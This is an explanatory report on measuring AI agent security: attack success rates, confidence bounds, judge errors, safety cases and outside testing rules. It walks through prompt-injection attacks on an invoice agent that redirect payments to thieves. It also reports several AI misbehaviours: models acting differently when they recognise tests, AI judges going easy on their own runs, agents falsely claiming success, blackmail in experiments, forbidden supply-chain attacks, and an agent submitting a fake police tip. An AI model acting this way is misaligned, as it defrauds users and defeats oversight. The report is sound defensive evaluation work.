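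A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new way of jailbreaking a Llama 2 model and 31% for an established one. The new method drew 392 answers to each harmful request and submitted the most promising, while the older method got a single answer. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try produces at least one success 98% of the time. In their own experiment, they simply repeated each harmful request 50 times, with the model set to vary its answers widely. At least one try worked for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in another study had reached 88% on the same model, though a different judge scored the answers.

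The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is often false. Across five harmful tasks from its hijacking experiment, CAISI found an average success rate of 57% after one try and 80% after 25 tries at each attack. If every attack had a 57% chance on each try, the average after 25 tries would have been almost exactly 100%. So some attacks must have worked quickly while others kept failing.

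CAISI's results for each task matter more than the 57% average, which hides large differences in how often the attacks succeeded and how much harm they could do. The mildest task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and the worst was to email out the user's five largest files, delete them and demand a ransom. Data theft succeeded relatively rarely but would do great damage. Running a malicious program succeeded often and could open the way to many further attacks, so it deserved attention first.

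The invoice firm's 12 successes are just as uneven:

| Attack idea | Wrong payments | How the money left |
|---|---|---|
| Merged duplicates | 7 of 10 | Five without the clerk, two with the clerk's approval |
| Lookalike name | 4 of 10 | With the clerk's approval |
| Corrected typing error | 1 of 10 | With the clerk's approval |
| The other 27 ideas | 0 of 270 | No wrong payments |

A thief who picked ideas at random would have about a 12% chance of being paid within three invoices. One who knew about merged duplicates would have about a 97% chance, if that idea's 70% success rate is accurate. The rate might be too high, because the best of 30 results is usually partly due to luck. The firm should test the idea again on fresh invoices before reporting a success rate.

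Merged duplicates is also the most damaging of the three. The planted text gets the agent to combine two supplier records and keep the thief's account number, so payments for the supplier's later, genuine invoices would also go to the thief. A report that gives only a rate hides such differences in severity. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick broke the rules in fewer runs than GPT-5.5 (16% against 21%), but its average severity score was more than twice as high, partly because the scale also counts negligence that falls short of a violation.

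### When nothing fails

An agent can pass every case and still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the agent passes n independent cases with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For the 29 cases in the drone builders' suite, the bound is about 9.8%. An agent that failed almost one time in ten would still pass all 29 cases in one test out of 20.

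For the invoice builder's 300 cases, the bound is about 1.0%, so by this calculation its perfect score is just enough to support the 1% claim. One wrong payment would have raised the bound to about 1.6%.

Both bounds apply only to further cases drawn from the same source as those tested. The builder's collection of published attacks contained nothing about merging supplier records. The builder could have run 3,000 cases from that collection and lowered the bound to 0.1% without learning of the attack that worked seven times out of ten.

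Very large tests can have this weakness too. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a program that allows an agent's actions, refuses them or sends them to a person. The program allowed nothing unsafe in 60,000 artificial cases, which the formula would turn into a bound of 0.005%. But its builders generated the correct answers from the same kind of rules that the program enforces. To their credit, they calculate their margins of error from 30 separately generated batches and call the independence of all 60,000 cases a fiction. They also had two people label 150 other cases. The program again allowed nothing unsafe, but it sent a human reviewer 30 of the 80 actions that both people would have allowed.

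### Cases that fail together

It can be hard to tell how many independent cases a test contains, because near-copies tend to pass or fail together. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) tested its authors' screening program for genetic designs on 288 legitimate plans, and the program wrongly refused none. If the plans were independent, the upper bound on the rate of wrong refusals is 1.03%. But all 288 came from three templates, and if each template counts as one case, the bound is 63.2%. The paper reports both bounds, which is good practice and rather rare.

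Li and colleagues had a milder version of the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in 80 runs, but the runs were two versions each of 40 scenarios. They counted the 40 scenarios and, using a slightly stricter formula, reported an upper bound of 8.81% on the rate of rule-breaking. Counting the 80 runs would have given about 4.5%.

If all 300 of the invoice firm's cases were independent, a standard method called the Wilson interval would put the true rate between 2.3% and 6.9%, with 95% confidence. For correlated cases, the firm can divide the sample by the design effect:

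design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of variants of each idea, ten in this test, and ρ is the correlation between their results. ρ is zero when one variant's result doesn't help predict the others, and one when all variants of an idea succeed or fail together. The results in the firm's table give a ρ of about 0.5. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 300 cases provide about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 1.2% to 12.9%.

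The builder's 1% claim fails either way, because both intervals lie above 1%. With correlated cases, the lower end is only slightly above 1%, and a correlation above about 0.7 would bring it below. But the claim doesn't depend on the average alone, since an attacker can use merged duplicates every time. Seven successes in ten would be almost impossible at a true rate of 1%.

The same correction weakens the builder's own evidence. If its 300 cases were also ten variants each of 30 ideas, with the same correlation, its perfect score would support an upper bound of about 5.3% on the failure rate. That would not establish the 1% claim, even if the outsiders had never run their test.

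By the same formula, testing 100 attack ideas on three invoices each would also take 300 runs and give about as much information as 150 independent cases. Thinking of 100 good ideas is hard, though. No confidence interval corrects for the choice of ideas, because nobody can draw a random sample from all the attacks that thieves might invent.

### Wrong verdicts

These calculations depend on each case being scored correctly. The invoice firm can do this easily, because a program can compare the account number in each payment order with the original list. But many tests rely on software that reads the agent's words, and that software can be badly wrong.

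*Agentic Security* (2026) describes a testing tool that reported a large number of successful jailbreaks. Most were refusals that the tool miscounted because they quoted the forbidden phrase it was searching for. According to the same paper, typical scorers of this type recognise about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless replies. If the invoice firm had used one, it would have flagged about 11 of the 12 real successes and about 86 of the 288 failures, for a reported success rate of 32% instead of 4%. Only one in nine of the reported successes would have been real. False alarms inflate the score most when attacks seldom work, because there are more failures to misread.

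The general formula, which Chouldechova and colleagues derive, is:

expected measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

Here a is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems both fail 50% of the time, and a judge is right about 80% of each system's outputs. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge tends to miss successes against one system and count false ones against the other. A buyer comparing the two products would see a difference that doesn't exist. An overall accuracy figure is therefore not enough, and testers should check the judge separately on each product.

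AI models now do much of this judging, sometimes of their own work. Li and colleagues used four models as judges and compared each one's verdicts on its own runs with those of the other three. GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found violations in their own runs less often than the other judges did, by 2.5, 3.8 and 5.0 percentage points respectively. Claude Opus 4.7 showed no leniency, but the other judges had found no violations in its runs, so there was no room for any. Including the self-judgements would have changed only six of 318 verdicts, all from a violation to a pass, and would not have changed the ranking of models. Nobody compared the panel's verdicts with human ones, so the study could not detect errors that all four judges shared.

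Even without any self-interest, an AI judge's mistakes can also make an agent look safer than it is. Dingeto and Leeney had GPT-5.4 re-score 178 attempts that Claude Haiku had judged, in a run where Haiku was also the attacker and the target. The two judges agreed in 92.1% of cases on whether harm had occurred. In 11 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.4 found harm where Haiku had seen none. Using GPT-5.4's scores would raise the share of attempts judged harmful from 52% to 56%.

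Judges have more trouble when an agent claims to have done something it hasn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether five AI judges could tell false claims of success from true ones. Given one true claim and one false one, the best set-up on one benchmark would pick out the false one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the judges the full specification of the task made no real difference. On another benchmark, they treated long, complicated series of tool calls as signs that the job was done, whether or not anything had changed. This is another reason to score the invoice agent by the bank's record.

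*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to commercial red-teaming services, which generate attacks automatically and then grade the outcome themselves. The services use different criteria, and an agent may seem to comply without doing anything, so GreyZone ignores the service's verdict and inspects the application. In one of its two case studies, an office assistant at first refused to reveal a confidential memo, but revealed it after the attacker's fifth message. A separate program confirmed the leak by finding all three protected details in the group chat. A score based on the first reply would have recorded a safe result. In the other case, ten messages failed to extract a secret key from a coding agent. Zhou and colleagues conclude only that the service did not demonstrate this attack, not that the agent is secure. Two cases are too few to show how often such services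 are wrong.

They also keep separate records of attacks that never reached the agent and attacks it resisted. If the invoice firm's mail server had rejected 20 of the hostile invoices, the score would be 12 out of 280, because the agent did not resist invoices it never read.

A tester who has to use an automated scorer should first compare its verdicts with human ones on some of the test's own cases, much as *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) does for eight common scorers. Checking only the reported successes would not reveal successful attacks that the scorer missed, and checking a few of the reported failures would not help much. If a person reviewed 60 of the firm's 288 failures and found no mistakes, the rest could still plausibly include a dozen successes, enough to double the success rate.

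### Which part stopped the attack

A correct score can still be credited to the wrong part of the system. When a builder puts a guardrail (a filter that screens requests) in front of a model, either the guardrail or the model can refuse a harmful request, and the published figure usually combines both kinds of refusal. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated them in *0%, 45%, or 99%* by counting the guardrail's standard refusal message, which replaces the model's answer whenever the guardrail blocks something.

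They tested one text-only guardrail on two models, with 100 requests for each combination of model and attack. The guardrail's share of all refusals depended on what it could read:

| What the guardrail could read | Its share of the refusals |
|---|---|
| Only a harmless caption, with the request inside an image | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 99% |

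The last condition can't occur in real use, because an attacker doesn't hand over the plain version. It appears in research because common testing software stores one copy of each request and passes it to every part of the defence. In another comparison, a model and a guardrail that could read images together refused 100 of 100 requests, with the guardrail making 99 of the refusals. With a guardrail that couldn't read images, the total was 91 of 100, and the guardrail made none of the refusals.

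Zhang and colleagues don't conclude that the second arrangement is unsafe, because the model refused on its own. The danger is that a builder will trust the guardrail and then switch to a model that refuses less.

The invoice firm can separate its results in a similar way. Suppose that the agent ignored the planted text in 251 of the 288 failed attacks. In the other 37, it asked the clerk to approve the thief's payment, and the clerk refused. Together with the 12 attacks that succeeded, attackers therefore hijacked the agent in 49 of 300 cases, or 16%, and the clerk stopped about three-quarters of those. But the clerk in this test was a fixed rule. A customer whose human clerk gets tired and approves everything should expect a rate closer to 16% than to 4%.

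### Models that recognise the test

A correct and well-attributed score still misleads if the agent recognises the test and behaves differently in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models would pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. The study measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they notice unprompted or act on it.

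Reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to tell whether it recognised a test, because models often don't mention it. The UK institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Its predecessor identified tests 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) explains that a model's score can rise or fall if it recognizes the test. The model may misbehave more if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, because nobody would get hurt, or behave better than it would in real use if it thinks somebody is checking its values.

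An agent's misbehavior in a test may partly reflect how artificial the test is. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that the model often pointed out flaws in the simulation, which may partly explain why it took more forbidden actions than earlier models. But it also attacked frequently when it was unsure whether its targets were real, so the flaws do little to excuse its behavior. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites tests of Gemini agents in which more realistic surroundings and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to nearly zero.

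*SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control simulated robots, found the opposite effect. When the reasoning of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suggested that it suspected a test, 24% of its runs were unsafe, compared with 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and the study found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one run, the model suspected a test, guessed that the testers wanted it to carry out a hazardous instruction, and did so.

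A model's behavior in a test may depend mainly on what it guesses the testers want. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied how Qwen3-32B responded to risky requests. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought a request was testing its abilities than when it thought the request was testing its limits. They also inserted such thoughts into its reasoning, and 10 of 11 insertions changed its compliance in the expected direction.

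Other experiments found much weaker effects. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which stated suspicion hardly changed the behaviour of open-weight models, and another in which thinking about being tested made models less likely to act covertly. Some of the disagreement may come from treating test recognition as a single trait. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found at least three weakly linked traits in tests of 37 open models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that knowledge about tests, picked up during training, may also make a model score better without any stated suspicion.

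*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. That is defensible when the question is whether a model has good intentions. Abandoning a hijacking test for the same reason would usually be excessive, because the tester can look for what gave the test away. An agent that becomes suspicious because an invoice contains odd instructions is doing what its owner wants, and it would have the same reason for suspicion in real use. But if it becomes suspicious because the bank looks fake, it may resist the attack, or go along with it, for a reason that wouldn't exist with a real customer.

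The firm can check for the second problem by showing the agent's model records of clean test invoices and of a customer's real invoices, and asking which are tests. If the model can tell them apart, the firm should rebuild the simulation from real material. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence from a simulation of real use of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In the simulation, all three measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use, generally much closer than in traditional tests.

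For the invoice agent, this would mean planting the attacks in copies of a customer's old invoices, with the names and account numbers changed. The builder might object that release 4.2 made the 12 wrong payments only because it detected that the money wasn't real. Rerunning merged duplicates on the more realistic invoices would test that objection.

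## Turning the results into a decision

The builder of the invented invoice agent claimed that attackers would succeed at most 1% of the time, but the security firm's attackers succeeded 4% of the time. A customer who had planned to install release 4.2 now knows the claim is false and still has to decide what to do about the agent. That decision is easier to make well if the customer settles most of it before the test begins.

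### Writing the rule before the test

Once the results arrive, each side can pick the number that supports its position. From the same 300 cases, the builder could cite the 27 of 30 attack ideas that never worked, while a nervous finance director could cite the one that worked seven times out of ten. The builder may also want a favourable reading because it has promised its investors a launch date. If the builder and the customer agree on a rule in advance, they choose which number counts before either knows whom it will favour. This protects the builder too, because a customer who regrets the purchase can't raise the standard after a good result.

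For the invoice agent, the customer and the builder could have signed this rule along with the claim:

| Result on the held-out cases | Decision agreed in advance |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 45 of 50 clean invoices processed correctly | No release, whatever the attack results |
| Any wrong payment without the clerk | No release; fix and re-test on new cases |
| Wrong payments only with the clerk's approval | No release; redesign the approval step and re-test |
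| No wrong payments, but an upper bound above 1% after allowing for similar cases | Release only if a person approves every new or changed bank account |
| No wrong payments, and an upper bound of at most 1% on the same basis | Release with the planned permissions and monitoring |

The rule permits no wrong payments, even though the claim allows a 1% rate, because with only 300 cases a single wrong payment would put the upper bound above 1%. Release 4.2 made five wrong payments without the clerk, so it can't go into use, and nobody has to argue about whether 4% is close enough to 1%.

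Testers might find a problem that no rule covers, such as the agent emailing the whole supplier register to a stranger. The customer should therefore keep the right to refuse the agent for a reason nobody foresaw. Anyone who wants to release it despite a failed condition should have to sign a written explanation.

Microsoft's *Establish Red Teaming Requirement for New Agent Deployments* recommends a similar gate for companies that use its testing tool. The company decides in advance which attacks to run, how severe a weakness must be to count as a failure, and who reviews the results. An agent that answers questions from a fixed set of documents gets a basic scan, while one that can make financial transactions gets a more thorough one. An agent that fails stays out of use until its developers fix the problems and rerun the scan. Reviewers can therefore block a deployment, but the developers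 submit the scan results, and nobody outside the company has to write an attack.

The customer should also keep a record of the decision and the reasons for it. Janssen (2026), in *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, proposes such a record for company boards that approve AI strategies. It lists each assumption behind a plan and grades the evidence for it, using terms such as "tested", "asserted" and "contradicted". Withheld evidence is graded "unknown", and that grade is itself a finding. Managers may correct factual errors but may not soften the findings. Janssen has not tried the method on real boards, and it concerns business plans, not agents, but the grades are easy to adapt. In the invoice customer's record, "the agent ignores instructions in invoices" would be graded "contradicted", and "our clerks check account numbers" would be graded "asserted", because the test used a fixed rule in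 place of the clerk.

### Choosing a response

A failed test does not have to lead to a permanent refusal. The decision depends on how much damage the harmful action would do, whether anyone could undo it, and how far the customer can trust the evidence.

| Response | When it fits | Example for an invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Severe or permanent harm that no practical limit would prevent | The agent needs unrestricted access to the bank account |
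| Restrict tools or permissions | Severe harm through a power the agent can do without | Remove its ability to edit supplier records |
| Add human approval | Severe harm through a rare action that a person can check | A clerk confirms each new bank account |
| Fix and re-test | A failure whose cause the builder understands | Correct the way the agent merges records |
| Accept with monitoring | Minor harm that someone will notice and can reverse | The agent files an invoice under the wrong expense category |

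Whether a loss can be reversed can matter more than its size. An accountant can correct a wrong expense category at the end of the month, but money sent to a thief's account may be gone within hours. Leaked data is worse still. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a specially written email expose sensitive data without any action by the user. A patch closed the flaw but could not retrieve any data that had already leaked. Monitoring alone is therefore a poor response to a risk of leaks.

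Restricting an agent's tools guards against harms that nobody has listed. In October 2026, Anthropic described an evaluation in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create and carry out examples of using web pages. The model found a page about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented tip to the police through its form, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026). The message went to spam and never reached the investigation. Anthropic's instructions had forbidden several sensitive actions but not submitting forms. Adding that rule would have dealt only with the action that had already gone wrong. The company has since restricted internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its controls work.

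Human approval works only if the person sees the right information and has time to read it. In the firm's test, the agent asked the stand-in clerk 44 times to approve a payment to a thief, and the clerk agreed seven times. An approval step that lets through 16% of attempted thefts gives large payments little protection. The agent had also written the summaries that the clerk relied on. Ordinary software should prepare the approval request instead and show the old and new account numbers side by side.

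The strength of the evidence should affect both what the customer decides and how long the decision lasts. Suppose a tester sees one payment go to an unknown account but can't reproduce it. That would justify suspending the agent's payment powers for a week while someone investigates, since the customer can easily restore them, but it would hardly justify a permanent ban. If testers have only four days and find nothing, the customer has learned little and should grant the agent no more permissions than it would grant an untested one.

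### Safety cases and counterexamples

A safety case is a structured argument from evidence to a safety claim. It divides the main claim into smaller ones that people can check separately. For the invoice agent, the argument might be that a thief will rarely get paid because planted text can't change the list of approved accounts, the agent asks the clerk before paying any other account, and the clerk refuses suspicious requests.

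Outside results belong next to the claim they support or contradict. The merged-duplicates attack contradicted the claim about the list. The agent may still have kept its builder's promise to pay only listed accounts without asking, but by then the thief's account was on the list. The lookalike names contradicted the claim about the clerk. With the results set out this way, the builder can see what to repair, and the customer can see that the claim about payments, even if true, gave no protection once the claim about the list had failed.

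Passing 300 tests can't prove that no invoice will ever fool the agent, because a thief can always write another, but a single invoice that fools it disproves the claim. It wouldn't disprove a claim that 1% of attacks succeed, since one success in 300 attempts is compatible with that rate. But if testers can repeat the successful attack, as they could with merged duplicates, a thief can repeat it too.

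The builder should be able to challenge a counterexample by showing, for example, that the testers used a power the claim did not cover, attacked a different version, or scored a harmless payment as a theft. The builder should not be able to dismiss a valid attack as unlikely, because an attacker will choose whatever works.

Anthropic's search for security incidents in its own tests shows how one counterexample can expose a faulty assumption. In July 2026, the company reported three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it realised in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, that its search had missed a set of tests with internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

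The first search missed the fourth incident because the transcripts that showed it were not selected for reading, so reading the selected ones more carefully would not have helped. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious. The second search is much better evidence than the first, but it could still miss incidents if the initial filter did not recognise the signs. An invoice tester can likewise miss a problem because the list of attack ideas does not cover it.

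### The repair of ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI had early access, which helped it understand the design, but it attacked the product after release. The attacks therefore could not have delayed the launch.

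CAISI found two traditional security flaws. It first thought other protections would stop attackers from using them, but when it combined them with an agent hijacking attack, the combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. Reviewers applying a release rule to each flaw separately could easily have passed both, so they should ask what an attacker could do with several minor flaws together.

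OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of receiving CAISI's report, but that speed doesn't show how well the repair worked. OpenAI's account mentions no re-test by CAISI, and neither does NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a short statement that refers readers to the companies for details. CAISI may have checked the repair privately. Customers who have only the two published accounts can reasonably believe that the original attack no longer works, but they have no evidence about whether variations on it still do.

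OpenAI published better evidence about its safeguards against biological misuse. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, the UK AI Security Institute repeatedly attacked these safeguards, and OpenAI strengthened them between attacks. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. According to OpenAI, the institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, an attack that worked against the whole system required sophisticated techniques, and developing one would set off many warnings. The institute could judge the repairs because it had attacked the repaired safeguards with advantages criminals would lack, such as access to the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models.

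A repair can also take longer than a day. In June 2026, OpenAI fixed a flaw called AgentForger four days after the security company Zenity disclosed it, as Kevin Townsend reported in SecurityWeek. The decision rule should specify what the builder must switch off until the repair is finished. For an agent that acts on websites where the user has logged in, the builder could suspend access to those accounts and leave ordinary browsing available.

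### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The rate of successful attacks was enough to decide on release 4.2, but some safety cases rest on much less direct evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Its argument has eight main claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic has considered enough of the possible threats.

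Anthropic supports its claim about unnoticed misalignment with four other claims. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests, and "somewhat unlikely" given its training process and its experiments with deliberately harmful training. From these it concludes that unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion, but only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, test results could be misleading for earlier models as well as current ones. As with similar test cases, the errors may be correlated, and here nobody can calculate how strongly.

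Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report was not enough to rule out misalignment confidently, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

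The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before METR had its current access. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it did neither, and its comments changed none of the conclusions.

Someone deciding whether to keep using the models should pay more attention to the reasons than to the agreement. Good safeguards might still work on a somewhat more capable model, but limited capability stops being a reason for confidence once a model improves enough, which could happen with the next release. METR also found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

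In November, METR reached a similar conclusion about the risk that AI could dangerously speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. Together, the reviews support continued use of the July models but give no reason to accept the same argument for a more capable successor.

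Outside criticism can also lead a builder to change its evidence or its safeguards. METR's October 2026 test of OpenAI's internal monitoring found gaps, and OpenAI extended its monitoring. When a builder revises a safety case, readers should still be able to see what was wrong with the original. METR (2026) made this possible in March by publishing its reviews of both the first and revised versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews of Anthropic's February risk report, with an appendix on the differences.

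### Why a re-test needs new cases

The invoice builder has to see the 12 wrong payments to repair release 4.2. If the customer then reruns the same 300 invoices and nothing goes wrong, the builder may have removed the weakness or may only have taught the system to handle those invoices.

This can happen without any attempt to cheat. A developer might read the merged-duplicates invoices, add a filter for requests to combine supplier records, and rerun the test. All seven wrong payments disappear, but an invoice that asks for the same change in different words still gets through. The developer could also train the model on the disclosed attacks, or adjust a filter until it catches every one. After each round, the score on the old cases improves but becomes less useful for predicting how the agent would handle new ones.

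In one version of Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs. Several later models never did so in the original test, but the test was well known by then, and Anthropic warned that prior knowledge of it could have influenced the results, as Exame reports.

Old cases are still useful for checking that a repaired fault has not returned, provided the customer reports their score separately. But even a set that nobody has trained on can become too easy. In its system card for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI said it would soon stop publishing results from an older safety test, on which the agent and OpenAI's earlier model o3 did equally well. It introduced a harder set, with longer conversations, to get a more useful signal.

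The easiest way to have new cases ready is to write them before the first test. The invoice firm could prepare 60 attack ideas, use 30, and keep the rest away from the builder and its servers. Before the re-test, it should replace a few of the unused ideas with new attacks on the repaired part, because a repair may stop the reported attack but miss very similar ones.

### Releasing the invoice agent

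In the hypothetical release 4.3, the builder has fixed how the agent merges records and included the full account number in every request to the clerk. The firm tries 30 new attack ideas on ten fresh invoices each. None of the 300 attempts succeeds, and the agent processes 49 of 50 clean invoices correctly.

As with the builder's own perfect score, the upper bound is 1.0% if the cases are independent and about 5.3% if they resemble each other as much as the first set did. The firm can't tell from the re-test which figure is more accurate, because it can't calculate a correlation when every result is the same. The signed rule requires an allowance for similar cases, so the firm uses the correlation from the first set, which gives the 5.3% bound. The customer may therefore release the agent only if a person approves every new or changed bank account.

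The agent's score was perfect, and its true failure rate may well be close to zero. But the test could not rule out a rate five times higher than the builder promised, and the customer might never recover the stolen money.

More testing would help if the firm tried more ideas. The table assumes the same correlation as before, and that no attack succeeds:

| Attack ideas | Invoices per idea | Total cases | Equivalent independent cases | Upper bound |
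|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 59 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 1.0% |

Running the 30 ideas on ten times as many invoices would barely lower the bound, because at this correlation they can't provide more information than 60 independent cases, however often they are repeated.

But if the firm tries each idea only once, it has a 30% chance of missing an attack that works 70% of the time, and it would then never learn how dangerous that attack was. With three tries, the chance of missing it falls below 3%. Testing 200 ideas on three invoices each would be a good compromise and lower the bound to 1.0%, though the firm might need months to think of 200 ideas that really differ.

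Having a person approve only new or changed bank accounts would cost much less. Suppose the customer receives 2,000 invoices a month and 20 of them involve such an account. A clerk can phone those 20 suppliers, using the number already in the register, never the one on the invoice. A clerk who had to approve all 2,000 payments would soon stop checking them.

The customer should enforce the condition with ordinary software outside the agent. The agent could read the supplier register but not edit it, and the payment system would reject any account that a person had not confirmed. A planted instruction might still fool the model, but the thief would also have to get past the phone call. Since this arrangement differs from the one in the re-test, the firm should check it before release by trying to edit the register, pay an unconfirmed account and find another way to add one.

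With that condition in place, the agent could pay confirmed accounts up to its $5,000 limit without asking. The customer could rely on monitoring to catch less serious mistakes, such as paying a regular supplier twice. A double payment would show up in the monthly accounts, and the supplier would normally return the money or deduct it from the next bill.

### When the approval expires

The customer's approval covers release 4.3 with its current model, tools and permissions, and a change to any of these reopens the claim. If the builder switches models, the firm has to repeat the attacks. If the agent gains a tool for reading suppliers' emails, a thief no longer needs to send an invoice, and the customer and the builder have to rewrite the claim before anyone can test it. Raising the payment limit to $50,000 would make each theft more costly and let more payments go through without the clerk.

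The builder may not control all of these changes, because another company usually supplies the model and may update it without changing its name. The builder's contract with that company should guarantee a fixed version or require notice of any update, and the customer's contract should require the builder to pass that notice on.

Requiring a full test after every small correction would give the builder a reason to delay security fixes. If a change doesn't affect the model, tools or permissions, the firm could run the old cases and a few dozen new ones. The customer could also approve a range of future versions in advance, much as the 2025 sabotage report that METR reviewed covered some of Anthropic's future models. The limits of that range should be easy to check, such as "the same model with corrected spelling in its instructions". With a limit like "no major changes", the builder and customer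 could disagree about which changes are major.

Approval should also end on a fixed date, perhaps after six months for the invoice agent, because attackers keep improving even if the agent stays the same. The builder can look for new weaknesses in the meantime. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company keeps attacking its browser agent after release, using automated attackers trained by reinforcement learning, and fixes the weaknesses they find. If the invoice agent's builder discovers a working attack this way, it should have to tell its customers immediately, even if their approval has months left.

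A theft from any customer should suspend the approval at once. Each customer needs a plan for a suspension, because suppliers must still be paid. The agent could continue to read invoices and prepare payments, but not send them. A clerk would check each account number against a copy of the register that the agent had never been able to edit.

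## Making outside testing compulsory

A customer with enough bargaining power can refuse to install an agent until outsiders have attacked it. Most buyers lack that power, and a person whose data leaks through some other company's agent had no contract to negotiate. To protect both groups, a government, an insurer, a certification body or a very large buyer has to require outside testing.

Many rules in force or under discussion give outsiders some part in checking a company's work, but few require them to write attacks.

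### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to put controls on their models, have an internal team check those controls, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the reports. The auditor or evaluator is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

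An auditor could do that job without attempting any attacks, by confirming that a filter is on, alerts reach the right staff and somebody reads them. An auditor who also tried to get a forbidden action past the filter would learn more. The accord permits such attempts but does not require them. It also names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and leaves the companies to agree on standards at regular meetings.

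The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to a timetable with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Put staff in charge of watching over model safety; engage an outside auditor; publish a schedule for technical safety controls |
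| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for the controls; try to convene the board committee that checks compliance |

There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every other deadline with an auditor who has signed a contract but examined nothing.

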